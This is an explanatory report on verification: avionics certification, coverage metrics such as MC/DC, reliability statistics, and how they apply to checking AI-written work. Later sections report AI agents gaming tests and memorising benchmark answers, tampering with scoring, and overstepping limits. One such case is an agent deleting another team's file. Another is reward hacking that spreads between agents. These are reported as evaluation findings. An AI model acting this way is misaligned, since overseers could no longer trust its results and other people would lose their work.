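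Civil aircraft depend on the same principle. Hilderman notes that a level A system must be 100 times as reliable as a level B system, and argues that most of this improvement has to come from redundant hardware and system design. This helps explain how level A software could cost only slightly more than level B software while the whole product costs much more. It also means a software budget understates what a manufacturer spends on safety.

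With a limited checking budget, avionics makers concentrate skilled effort where a failure would do the most harm, and they design the aircraft so that no single program has to be perfect. A company that uses AI could do the same by checking a draft memo lightly and a change to a payment system heavily, and by limiting the damage any one error can do. But engineers assess an aircraft part once, because its function is known, while people can put the output of a general-purpose AI system to many uses, and somebody has to judge the possible harm of each.

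### Software that learns from data

The trace record depends on a written reason for every part of the program. Engineers can write a requirement for how far away a neural network must recognise a runway in a camera image, but no document explains why any one of the network's millions of internal numbers has its particular value. The network learned those values from example images during training. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by SAE International and EUROCAE, which are drafting a standard for such components, identifies this as the gap in current certification. People can't directly understand the learned design or trace its details back to what the function needs to do.

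Several DO-178C objectives therefore can't be usefully applied to a neural network. There are no low-level requirements to compare with the high-level ones, and a reviewer can't judge whether the learned values are accurate by reading them. Code coverage is weak evidence of thorough testing, because a single image may run almost every line of the program that does the arithmetic. Other objectives still apply. Engineers can trace and review the ordinary code that runs the network, test the network against its high-level requirements and control which version goes into the aircraft.

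Zietsman puts much of the blame on AI systems that can give different answers to the same input. That is a difficulty for language models that generate words partly at random, but a fixed network without random sampling normally gives the same answer every time and is still untraceable. A report Zietsman quotes describes the deeper problem better by calling the link between requirements and implementation "statistical rather than deterministic".

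The draft standard replaces the missing links with evidence about data and performance. Developers define the component's operating conditions, show where the training data came from and measure how often the component errs. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) takes a similar approach in a paper for an aviation conference, asking whether the data are representative, whether the model performs well on cases outside its training data and whether it tolerates disturbances. Much of the checking effort would then move from reading code to collecting and labelling examples.

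The drafters don't claim that this evidence is good enough for the most dangerous functions. As presented in August 2025, the standard applies only at level C or below, a limit the drafters say guards against the uncertainties of a new technology. Where they could not find a convincing way to check, they limited the harm a failure could do instead of asking for more checks of the same kind. The standard also covers only components that learn from labelled examples before deployment and then stay fixed. Its first edition leaves out reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward, and so excludes much of the training behind current AI agents.

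Progress has been slow. The joint committee began work in 2019, and a ballot that ended in April 2025 drew about 1,800 comments. The drafters then aimed to publish in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page lists the standard as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. A study of what reinforcement learning would require is due in mid-2027. Once published, the standard should become an accepted way to meet EASA's future rules, according to *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025).

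Those rules are unfinished too. EASA published its first proposal, on general standards for trustworthy AI, in November 2025. Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that comments closed in March 2026 and that the agency had not yet responded to them as of September. A second proposal will adapt the standards to individual areas of aviation. In June, EASA (2026) released a draft concept paper that extends its guidance to reinforcement learning and to operations where the human user is remote or absent.

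EASA also addresses AI tools used on the ground, such as a program that helps engineers work through certification requirements. If someone fully and independently verifies everything such a tool produces, the tool itself may need no approval. If people rely on its output without that check, EASA wants the maker to qualify the tool, which means producing evidence that it is dependable enough for the risk involved. A company can therefore spend money on checking the outputs or on qualifying the tool.

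Under the existing rules for tools, which Zietsman describes, a change to a qualified tool triggers an analysis of what it affects, and the maker must requalify those parts. A conventional code generator may stay the same for years, which spreads the cost of qualifying it over a lot of output, but AI developers often replace their models within months. Unless a company freezes one version and accepts falling behind, it may have to keep paying for requalification, and checking each output could be cheaper.

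## How coverage metrics decide when checking stops

Engineers can't try every case, so they need a rule for when to stop testing. According to *Coverage and its Discontents* (Groce, Alipour and Gopinath, 2014), people want to know whether a set of tests will detect enough bugs, but in most settings that matter they can't find that out directly. Engineers instead draw up a finite list of things to exercise, such as every line of the program, and measure coverage, which is the share of the list that the tests have exercised.

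Full coverage means only that the tests have exercised every item on the list of things to cover. A fault can remain, because a line of code that works for one input may fail for another. The usefulness of a coverage figure therefore depends on what the list contains.

### From statements to MC/DC

The simplest coverage metric is statement coverage, the share of a program's statements that run at least once during the tests. If a line divides by x and a test runs it with x = 2, the line counts as covered, even though it will fail when x is 0.

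Branch coverage, which avionics engineers call decision coverage, requires the tests to make each decision in a program come out both true and false. A decision is a true-or-false expression that controls what the program does next. Suppose a program subtracts a discount from loyal customers' bills. One test with a loyal customer runs every statement, but branch coverage also requires a test with a customer who gets no discount.

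Many decisions combine several conditions. For example, a program might raise the spoilers on an aircraft's wings after landing if the pilot has armed them (A) and either the left wheels (B) or the right wheels (C) carry weight. The decision is "A and (B or C)", and its three conditions have eight combinations of true and false. The tests TTF and FTF, which list the values of A, B and C in order, make the decision true and then false, so they achieve full decision coverage. But a faulty program that leaves out the right wheels and computes "A and B" would pass both tests.

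Requiring each condition to take both values doesn't help much. The tests TTT and FFF meet this requirement, but a program that wrongly computes "A or B or C" passes both. Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) requires tests to show that each condition can change the result while the others stay the same. Four of the eight combinations are enough here.

| Condition | Tests that differ only in this condition | Results |
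|---|---|---|
| A | TTF and FTF | true, false |
| B | TTF and TFF | true, false |
| C | TFT and TFF | true, false |

These four tests expose both faulty programs, since "A and B" fails on TFT and "A or B or C" fails on FTF. They would still miss a program that raises the spoilers only when exactly one side carries weight. That program fails only on TTT, the normal state after landing, when both sets of wheels are on the runway. Of the 255 possible wrong truth tables for three conditions, 15 pass these four tests. A tester who worked from the requirements would surely try a normal landing. Avionics rules therefore base testing on requirements and use code coverage to look for gaps.

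Each new test in the example flips one condition of an earlier test, so n conditions need about n + 1 tests, while testing every combination would take 2ⁿ. Ten conditions need about 11 tests instead of 1,024, and 20 need about 21 instead of about a million. According to Rapita Systems, DO-178C requires tests of every requirement at level D, then adds full statement coverage at level C, full decision coverage at level B and full MC/DC at level A.

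The MC/DC score also depends on how the programmer lays out the code. If one line computes X as "B or C" and the next computes "A and X", three tests satisfy MC/DC for both lines (TTF, TFF and FFT, giving the values of A, B and C in order). In the only test where C is true, A is false, so C never affects the final result and the tests could miss a fault in how the program handles it. By splitting the logic across lines this way, a company can reach the same score with less testing without breaking any rule.

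### Functional coverage and planted faults

Lists taken from the code can't reveal that something is missing from the code, so chip engineers also measure functional coverage, using a list of situations from the specification. For a buffer that stores data packets, the list might include the buffer being empty, being full, and receiving a packet while full. Engineers also list combinations. With four ports, three packet sizes and two priority levels, there are 24 kinds of packet to try. The list contains only situations that someone thought of, so a missed one doesn't lower the coverage percentage.

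Mutation testing evaluates tests by adding faults to the program. A tool makes many copies of the program, called mutants, each with one small change, such as "and" in place of "or". It runs the tests on every mutant, and the mutation score is the share of mutants on which at least one test fails. Tests that run every line but never check the results can reach full statement coverage, yet they would detect few mutants except those that crash.

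Mutation testing takes a lot of computing time because the tool may have to run the tests on tens of thousands of mutants. Some mutants also behave exactly like the original program, so no test can detect them. For example, if a loop counts up from zero and stops when the count equals 10, a mutant that stops when the count is at least 10 does the same thing. No general method can identify all such mutants, so engineers have to inspect the survivors by hand or accept an imprecise score.

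### How a chip project closes coverage

Chip engineers use constrained random tests to cover most of the situations on their functional coverage list. A program generates random inputs within rules that keep them legal, such as a maximum packet length, and a tool marks off each listed situation when it occurs in simulation. Coverage rises quickly at first and then flattens.

Suppose the list has 1,000 situations and each test produces one of them, all equally likely. The first 1,000 tests would cover about 63% of the list, the second thousand another 23% and the third another 9%. Covering the whole list would take about 7,500 tests on average. Coverage of a real chip slows down more sharply because some situations, such as a buffer filling up at the same clock tick as an error signal, are much rarer than others.

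Engineers then work through the remaining gaps one by one. They may adjust the constraints so that random tests fill the buffer more often, or write a test by hand that puts the design directly into the untested situation. They may also find that the design can never reach that situation and remove it from the list. Each removal raises the coverage percentage without any new testing, so a second engineer should check the reasons for it.

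Coverage closure is the point at which the project meets its coverage targets. The decision to sign off and release the design to the factory also depends on whether the latest version passes its tests, how serious the known bugs are and how many new ones appear each week. A falling number of new bugs can mean that few are left or that the tests have stopped reaching anything new.

A project can also close coverage and still have the failures between separately verified parts that Siemens EDA describes, because its list may omit the situations that cause them. If two blocks each have 100 listed situations, their separate lists total 200 items, but there are 10,000 possible pairs. Teams can't list every pair for every combination of blocks, so they have to judge which pairs matter.

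### Does coverage predict fault finding?

Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014) tested this in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, using five Java programs of about 80,000 to 724,000 lines. They drew 31,000 random selections from the developers' tests, with 1,000 selections of each size, and measured each selection's coverage and the share of planted faults it detected.

Across test selections of all sizes, those with higher coverage tended to detect more faults. The rank correlations were between 0.79 and 0.95, where 1 would mean that coverage and fault detection ranked the selections identically. But larger selections both cover more code and detect more faults. Among selections of the same size, the correlation was usually low to moderate. It fell from at least 0.80 to almost zero for the program Joda Time, and from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85 for Apache POI.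 Stronger kinds of coverage were hardly better than statement coverage at predicting fault detection.

Inozemtseva and Holmes concluded that coverage is useful for finding undertested code but shouldn't be a target. They also suggested that the MC/DC requirement in avionics "may increase expenses without necessarily increasing quality". Their evidence about MC/DC is weak because they measured a related criterion instead, and the test suites they selected rarely reached very high coverage, whereas avionics rules require 100%. Some earlier studies found that higher coverage helped only when it was close to 100%.

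*Should We Use Mutation Score Instead of Coverage* (2015), one reply to the paper by a researcher in mutation analysis, pointed out that the paper's main result was a strong relation between raw coverage and mutation score, which weakened only among test suites of equal size. Developers usually raise coverage by adding tests, so holding the number of tests fixed removes much of the benefit they would get.

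Developers also seldom choose between several test suites for one program, so *Code coverage for suite evaluation by developers* (2014) compared suites across many open-source projects. It found that statement coverage was the best predictor of how many planted faults a suite detected. Inozemtseva and Holmes questioned whether that analysis could separate the effect of coverage from that of suite size, since the two rise together. Chen, Gopinath, Holmes and colleagues (2020) compared coverage-based, mutation-based and random testing, and proposed a way to estimate how well a list of test goals represents a given fault. This is probably a better question than whether coverage works in general, because a list can represent arithmetic slips well and missing features badly. Planted faults are similarly biased away from missing features, because a tool makes them by changing existing code.

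In *An Empirical Evaluation of the MCDC Coverage Criterion*, Dupuy and Leveson (2000) studied real faults in about 6,000 lines of software that controlled the orientation of the HETE-2 scientific satellite. They first tested the software against its specification, then measured MC/DC and wrote more tests for the gaps. Much of the untested code handled errors, such as a faulty magnetometer. One of the new tests simulated an incorrect magnetometer value and crashed the program.

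The coverage analysis also exposed a fault involving the satellite's solar paddles. Developers had changed the record of whether the paddles were open from one bit to four, but parts of the code still expected one. As a result, when the paddles were open, the software used the wrong figures for the satellite's mass distribution. The effect was too small to notice in the earlier tests.

Measuring coverage and writing the extra tests took about 40% of total testing time. MC/DC added little to that time, because only 11% of the decisions had more than one condition. Dupuy and Leveson concluded that weaker coverage would not have been enough, but the one problem they describe as needing MC/DC was harmless, and decision coverage would also have exposed the paddle fault. Their study, which covers only one program, therefore gives stronger support for looking for untested code than for MC/DC in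 particular.

These results are compatible. A coverage percentage is a poor way to rank test suites of similar size, but a list of what the tests missed helped engineers find faults in flight software. Managers who look only at the percentage therefore miss most of the benefit of measuring coverage.

### Which tests AI-written code has to pass

Checking of AI-written code often stops when the code passes a set of tests written for a human solution. SWE-bench Verified, until recently a standard measure of coding ability, has 500 problems from open-source Python projects. A model receives the old code and a description of the problem, and its change counts as correct if it passes tests the model can't see.

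OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4%. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests rejected correct solutions over details such as the name of a function that the description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description didn't request. Because the audit focused on problems that models tended to fail, the rate across all 500 problems in the set is probably lower. But even if all the other problems were sound, 82 of the 500, or 16%, would be flawed.

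Code can also pass its tests when a maintainer, someone who decides which changes enter a project, would reject it. For METR's *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests (proposed code changes) without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. They would have rejected about half of those that passed the tests, for reasons that included poor style, damage to other code and failure to fix the problem. This estimate allows for disagreement among maintainers, who accepted only 68% of the human-written changes that the projects had merged. The AI models dated from 2024 and 2025 and had no chance to respond to feedback, so current agents may do better.

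OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement but withdrew the recommendation after a later audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. In 9.4% of all tasks, human reviewers most often chose low test coverage, which lets incomplete fixes pass, as the main fault.

Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, has tried to build a benchmark around maintainers' decisions about whether to merge a change. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports that maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each task, writing tests and other criteria for a change they would merge. A solution that fails any essential criterion scores zero. The criteria can limit which files the agent may change, and a language model judges qualities such as readability. Tests that the agent writes must fail on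 the original, broken code. This is similar to mutation testing, but it uses the real bug instead of a planted one.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) has 43% more essential criteria than the previous version and puts more weight on thoroughness. For example, if the request mentions a bug in one place and the same bug exists in related code, the agent should fix both. Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 54.6% on the previous version to 45.5%, while Kimi K3 fell from 44.2% to 17.7%, so the gap between them grew from 10.4 percentage points to 27.8. The new tasks are also larger, so stricter grading may explain only part of the change.

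Such criteria take a long time to write. At 40 hours each, the 150 tasks in the first FrontierCode took at least 6,000 hours. Cognition can reuse the tasks for every model it tests, but a company could not spend a week writing criteria for each routine change to its own software.

### What happens when training aims at the metric

A chip changes in response to test results only if an engineer changes it, but an AI model changes whenever developers use the results to train it. Training makes the model more likely to produce whatever scores well, including wrong answers that pass. Suppose a model writes 100 solutions, of which 50 are right, 5 are wrong but pass the tests, and 45 are wrong and fail. The tests accept 55 solutions, and 9% of those are wrong. If 60 are right after training and 30 are wrong but pass, the pass rate rises from 55% to 90%, but a third of the accepted solutions are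 wrong.

In this invented example, the tests stay the same, but the share of wrong solutions they accept (the false acceptance rate) rises from 10% to 75%. A developer who relied on the 10% measured before training would badly underestimate how many wrong solutions now pass. Managers can cause the same problem by rewarding programmers for coverage, because the easiest way to raise it is to write tests that run a lot of code but check very little.

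Models can also learn a particular test's answers. OpenAI found that every leading model it examined could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem description for some SWE-bench Verified tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of these tasks, the hidden tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description didn't clearly specify. The model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the software's release notes.

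To make FrontierCode harder to exploit, Lu and colleagues keep the tasks private and asked task authors to act as lazy or hostile programmers trying to get a passing score with a wrong solution. But Cognition trains models as well as grading them. Its *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) advertised a score of 50.0% on FrontierCode 1.1, while SWE-2 scored only 23.9% on version 2.0. The drop gives little reason to suspect that Cognition trained SWE-2 towards the older test, because Kimi K3, the model from which Cognition built SWE-2, fell by almost the same amount, and SWE-2 stayed about six points ahead of it on both versions.

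### Attempts to define coverage for AI systems

Developers of AI agents have no accepted equivalent of MC/DC. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) reports that they rely on project-specific judgements, such as what failure rate is tolerable.

One approach adapts code coverage to neural networks by counting how many of a network's internal units the tests activate. In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) tried several such metrics on language models and found that they usually reflected how varied the test inputs were. But inputs that caused errors raised coverage by only 0.32% more than inputs with harmless noise. Such metrics can help testers avoid repetitive tests, but they are not very useful for finding where a model fails.

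*Prompt Coverage Adequacy* (Tambon, Chenouard and colleagues, 2026) applies coverage to the prompt instead of the code. In one example, a prompt asks for a function that averages the whole numbers from n to m and returns −1 if n is greater than m. A faulty program leaves out the −1 case. Ordinary tests already run every line of that program, so a test with n greater than m adds no code coverage and looks redundant, even though it reveals the fault. The method splits the prompt into requirements and uses a language model to estimate which tests bear on each one.

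Tests generated with this method found 49% and 57% of the faults in two collections of programming problems, compared with 18% and 24% for tests guided by code coverage. The method resembles requirements coverage, which avionics rules have long mandated. It may work less well on real requests, which leave much unstated. It also relies on a language model to determine what counts as covered.

For agents that use tools, *Testing Agentic Workflows with Structural Coverage Criteria* (2026) lists which agents can use which tools, which tools are off limits and which agents can delegate work to others. For a set of benchmark systems with 49 agents and 47 tools, this gave 403 items for tests to exercise. *AgentAssay* (2026) includes a simpler measure, the share of available tools that the tests use, and acknowledges that one trivial call to a tool counts as much as varied use of it. Statement coverage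 has the same weakness.

Developers can already apply older metrics, such as branch coverage, to the ordinary program code that surrounds a model and acts on its output. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (2026) found that existing tests of this code fully covered 14 of the 98 decisions that coordinated an agent's work and left 62 uncovered. New metrics won't help much if developers don't write the tests that branch coverage already requires.

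Safety evaluations need a list of possible harms, which is harder to write than a list of tools. Gaikwad (2026) argues in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* that if developers leave a harm off the list, human and automated testers working from that list will miss it. In one current model, non-English prompts produced harms that English benchmarks missed. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) analysed 210 benchmarks and found that most test known types of risk with fixed triggers.

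*Bench-2-CoP* (2025) compared benchmark questions with the dangerous capabilities named in the European Union's code of practice for AI. Only five questions concerned autonomy, and none concerned an AI system's ability to replicate itself or carry out AI research. Counting questions is a crude measure because one long task may reveal more about autonomy than many short questions, but a count of zero is still a clear gap. Current benchmarks are also far too small to rule out rare harms, even those they cover, as Kaur (2026) calculates in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*.

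Gaikwad proposes bringing in evaluators who work in different settings from the developers. Avionics rules require independent checkers for a similar reason, but those checkers start from written requirements. Evaluators of a general-purpose AI system would first have to help decide what to check.

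## How many errors remain after checking

Some wrong items usually get past checking. The expected number of these escapes from a single check is the number of items, times the share that are wrong, times the false acceptance rate. If 10% of 1,000 AI-written code changes are wrong and reviewers miss 10% of the wrong ones, about 10 wrong changes get through. If output grows to 10,000 changes and both rates stay the same, about 100 get through.

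### The wrong share among accepted items

People who use the accepted items may care more about the share that are wrong. Let q be the share of items that are right before checking, r the share of right items that the check accepts, and d the false acceptance rate. The check then accepts a share qr of all items correctly and a share (1 − q)d wrongly, so among accepted items the wrong share is

(1 − q)d / (qr + (1 − q)d).

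The table shows the result for 1,000 items when the check accepts every right item and 10% of wrong ones.

| Right before checking | Right items accepted | Wrong items accepted | Wrong share of accepted items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 990 | 1 | 0.1% |
| 90% | 900 | 10 | 1.1% |
| 50% | 500 | 50 | 9% |
| 10% | 100 | 90 | 47% |
| 1% | 10 | 99 | 91% |

The check is equally good in every row. A reviewer reliable enough for routine code, which is mostly right, could therefore be almost useless for screening speculative research ideas, which are mostly wrong. If only 10% of items are right, the check would have to let through only about one in 900 wrong items to bring the share of accepted items that are wrong down to 1%.

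Rejecting right items also raises the share of accepted items that are wrong. If the check in the 10% row accepted only half of the right items, 64% of what it accepted would be wrong. Stricter reviewing lowers this share only if it removes a larger proportion of the wrong items than of the right ones.

### The contamination trap

Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard (2026), in *NOVA*, apply similar arithmetic to AI systems that search for new knowledge. In their model, a system generates candidates, such as proofs or molecules, and a verifier accepts some of them into an archive. Developers then retrain the system on the archive.

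A right answer adds nothing if the archive already contains it. Let M be the share of candidates that are both right and new, and U the share that are wrong. If checking accepts a fraction r of right candidates and a fraction d of wrong ones, the wrong share of new entries is about dU / (rM + dU). This share rises as the system uses up the easy discoveries, because M shrinks while wrong candidates keep arriving.

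Suppose half of all candidates are wrong, and the verifier accepts every right candidate and 1% of wrong ones. When 30% of candidates are right and new, under 2% of new entries are wrong. When only 1% are right and new, a third of new entries are wrong, and at 0.1%, 83% are wrong. Avestimehr and colleagues call this the contamination trap. It is easy to overlook because half of all candidates are still right, even though most of those are repeats, so the wrong share of everything the verifier accepts stays at about 1%.

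To keep the share of new entries that are wrong below a limit f, the false acceptance rate can be at most rMf / (U(1 − f)). With a limit of 10%, the verifier in this example could let through 6.7% of wrong candidates at the start but only about 0.02% at the end, so it would have to become 300 times stricter as the remaining problems got harder.

Retraining can make the trap worse. If the verifier accepts a false result and training then rewards it, the system will generate that result more often. Developers can limit this by keeping each new version close to the original system, but the false results stay in the archive. In the model, wrongly rejecting a correct result does less damage because the system can find it again later.

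The model may overestimate the danger in some cases. It counts a false result every time the verifier accepts one, even if the system keeps repeating the same mistake, and a better system might also produce fewer wrong candidates. Systems that write mathematical proofs for a computer to check largely avoid this problem because the checker almost never accepts a false proof, but few other fields have such a good verifier.

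### What a run without failures can show

Developers rarely know the error rates in these formulas and have to estimate them by testing. If a system has probability p of failing each of n independent tests, its chance of passing them all is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e⁻ⁿᵖ when p is small. This chance drops to 5% when np is about 3, so after n tests without a failure, engineers can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 tests without a failure, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000.

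A commonly quoted target in civil aviation is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. By the same rule, showing that a system meets it would take three billion hours of operation without such a failure, or some 340,000 years. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out that even meeting the target would leave about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and an aircraft has many critical systems. They also note that the official figure excludes software faults, so avionics makers don't have to demonstrate it for their software.

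Butler and Finelli at NASA reached a similar conclusion the same year in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Testing one copy would take about 1.14 million years on average to produce a failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years, and developers of such expensive systems can rarely afford to test more than ten.

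Systems that run rarely are an exception. If a system handles one input a day in use but can process ten a second in testing, testing it to the same target takes only about 1.3 years. A flight control system handles ten or more inputs a second in normal use, so it can't gain much from faster testing. Testers also need to know the correct output for every input.

Butler and Finelli examined two possible shortcuts. One is to fix bugs as they appear, watch the failure rate fall and extrapolate. In an experiment with six programs, the rate fell quickly as programmers removed the first few bugs. But even if those trends continued, finding the last bug that had to be fixed to meet the target would alone take 45,000 to 680,000 years, depending on the program. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves the program less. Littlewood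 and Strigini saw this in tests of a command and control system. At one point, total testing time was 22 times the average time between failures that the system had reached. When that average had risen less than fourfold, total testing time was 70 times the new average.

The other shortcut is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and let the versions vote. Suppose three versions each fail once in a million runs, and the program runs once a second. If they fail independently, the chance that at least two fail on the same run within an hour is about one in 100 million. If their failures are correlated, the chance could be as high as about 1%. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of one program processed a million inputs, and they failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. One reason is that some inputs are hard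 for every team, and this is also a concern when several AI reviewers check the same work.

Littlewood and Strigini also used Bayesian reasoning, which updates a prior belief on evidence, to estimate the chance that a system with no failures so far will keep running without one. For an observer with no prior knowledge, a system that has run for t hours without failure has a t / (t + s) chance of running for another s hours without failure. After 1,000 failure-free hours, it has an even chance of lasting another 1,000, but only about a 0.1% chance of lasting another million.

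### What design evidence can add

Engineers usually know more about a program than its test record. They have reviewed the design, proved some of its properties and perhaps built similar programs. Littlewood and Strigini considered this evidence in 1993 and found that it helped less than one might hope. If a development method has succeeded on all n of its previous projects, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1) / (n + 2). After ten successes, the next project still has an 8% chance of missing its target. It may also differ from the earlier projects in important ways.

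Looking back at the debate in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) treated careful design and proof as evidence that a program has no relevant faults at all. They call the probability of this the program's probability of perfection. A program without such faults never fails, however long it runs, so even moderate confidence in perfection can be valuable.

Suppose engineers have good reason to be 99% sure that a program is free of dangerous faults, and it then runs for t hours without failing. The worst case is a fault that would appear about once in t hours. A more frequent fault would probably have appeared already, and a rarer one adds less risk. In this worst case, the chance of failure in the next hour is about 0.0037/t. Reducing that chance to one in a billion takes about 420 years of running without failure, which 1,000 copies working on different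 inputs could complete in five months. If the engineers are only 50% sure that the program is free of dangerous faults, the same reduction takes about 32,000 years.

Salako and Muhammad (2025) develop more general worst-case calculations in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, so that assessors don't have to defend one exact prior belief. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) applied a related method to self-driving cars. They agreed that road testing alone would take too many miles to be practical, but argued that knowledge of the design could help substantially if it gave strong reasons, before the car went on the road, to expect it to be safe.

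The starting belief is the weak point, because the calculation gives false reassurance if nobody can justify the 99%. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that nobody was collecting the data engineers would need to set such a number, namely how often a "proved" property turns out to be false. They also noted that faster computers had made very long simulated tests practical. But engineers then have to worry more about whether the test equipment and the expected answers are right.

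Some specialists reject numerical claims about software faults altogether. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues instead that such claims are possible in at least one meaningful case but unlikely to be practical in all cases. Littlewood and Strigini also say that no single numerical limit applies to all software, because a nuclear protection system with a few lines of code is very different from an air traffic control network.

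The 1993 argument still holds when testing is the only evidence, but design evidence can reduce the testing needed by a large factor. Engineers can't trace a neural network's learned values back to requirements, so claims about AI models have to rely more on test results. Those results are poor evidence that a failure is extremely rare.

### What the published rates count

In Wilson Research Group's *FPGA Functional Verification Trend Report* (2024), designers reported that non-trivial bugs escaped into production in 87% of FPGA projects. Siemens EDA reports that escapes had risen by the 2026 survey. Many FPGA teams do little verification before trying the design on a real chip, which worked well for simpler designs. They can also fix an escaped bug by reprogramming the chip, which may cost less than a respin.

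The 87% is the share of projects with at least one escaped bug, so it depends heavily on project size. If a design has 100 parts and each independently has a 2% chance of containing an escaped bug, about 87% of such designs will have at least one. The first-silicon success rate has the same limitation, since a single serious fault is enough to cause a respin.

Software engineers more often publish defect density, the number of known faults per thousand lines of code. The rule of thumb of 15 to 50 applies to new code, before most of the checking. Density is also a poor guide to how often a program fails. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A program with 100 such faults would fail about once in 50 years, far less often than a program with a single fault that appears every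 day.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, includes a test of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring and crossing boundaries the agent should respect. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate of the 20 models, at 0.8%. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, at 62.8% (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*).

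The difference between the best and worst models is too large to be chance, but small differences may be. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan ran each variant of a scenario five times. An agent that behaves well in all five runs could still cheat in up to 45% of runs of that variant, at 95% confidence. Gray Swan also sells private evaluations to AI developers, though Faisal reports that it pays for the public ones itself.

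These cheating rates measure how often agents cheat before anyone reviews their work, so they are not escape rates. In the acceptance formula, they belong with the share of wrong items, 1 − q. An agent that cheats in 5% of runs will cause few escapes if reviewers catch nearly all the cheating.

| Measure | What it counts | Divided by | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| FPGA escapes | Projects with at least one non-trivial escape | All FPGA projects surveyed | 87% in 2024 |
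| Defect density | Bugs in new code | Thousand lines of code | 15 to 50, by rule of thumb |
| Aviation target | Catastrophic failures | Hours of operation | One in a billion |
| Gray Swan's cheating rate | Runs in which the agent cheated | Test runs, averaged over scenarios | 0.8% to 62.8% |

The surveys and tests don't provide enough information to put these rates on one scale. To convert a defect density into failures per hour, an engineer would need to know how often each fault appears in use. To compare that failure rate with cheating by an AI agent, the engineer would also need to know how many tasks the agent performs an hour, how often reviewers catch the cheating and how much harm each case does.

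User reports can't show how often AI agents misbehave, because nobody knows how many tasks the agents completed without a complaint. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* lists 3,607 public reports of misbehavior, 121 of which an AI classifier rated severe. Nobody has verified the reports, but the collection is useful for learning what can go wrong.

Even two cheating rates may not be comparable, because testers use different definitions and detectors. Efroni (2026) notes in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* that both human inspection and AI judges can be unreliable. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) used an AI monitor that may miss some cases, so it treats its rates as lower bounds. The US standards agency NIST had people confirm each case of successful cheating it reported, which should remove most false alarms but can't recover missed cases.

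Detector errors matter most when cheating is rare. Suppose a detector catches 80% of cheating and wrongly flags 1% of honest runs. If an agent cheats in 0.8% of runs, the detector would flag 1.6% of runs, twice the true rate. If an agent cheats in 60% of runs, it would flag about 48%. To avoid this problem, Efroni builds loopholes into the tasks so that a program can detect when an agent uses one. This method is more reliable for the planted loopholes, but agents may also find others.

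### When errors are not random

The 3/n bound assumes that tests are independent and resemble real use. These assumptions fit a coin toss better than software. As Butler and Finelli explain, software doesn't wear out, and its faults are present from the beginning. Failures look random only because the inputs vary. If a program miscalculates interest in leap years, a million passed tests on dates in 2026 don't show how it will behave in 2028.

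Many tests can therefore provide only as much evidence as a few. Suppose a company runs 1,000 tests, made up of 100 small variations on each of ten situations, and the system handles every variation of a situation the same way. The company has only ten effective tests, so even if the ten situations are a random sample of real use, the bound is 26%, compared with 0.3% for 1,000 independent tests.

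Copies of a model also share its faults. If a model misreads a certain kind of contract, every company that uses it may make the same error in the same week. An average error rate of 0.1% can mean scattered mistakes that people correct one at a time, or it can mean that the model fails on every contract of a type that makes up 0.1% of the total. The second case can do much more harm if nobody notices the pattern.

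Agents that work together can also change each other's behaviour. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it, and 94% cheated if the teammate's cheat had been accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. An error rate measured on agents working alone could therefore be far too low for a team, and the errors would cluster.

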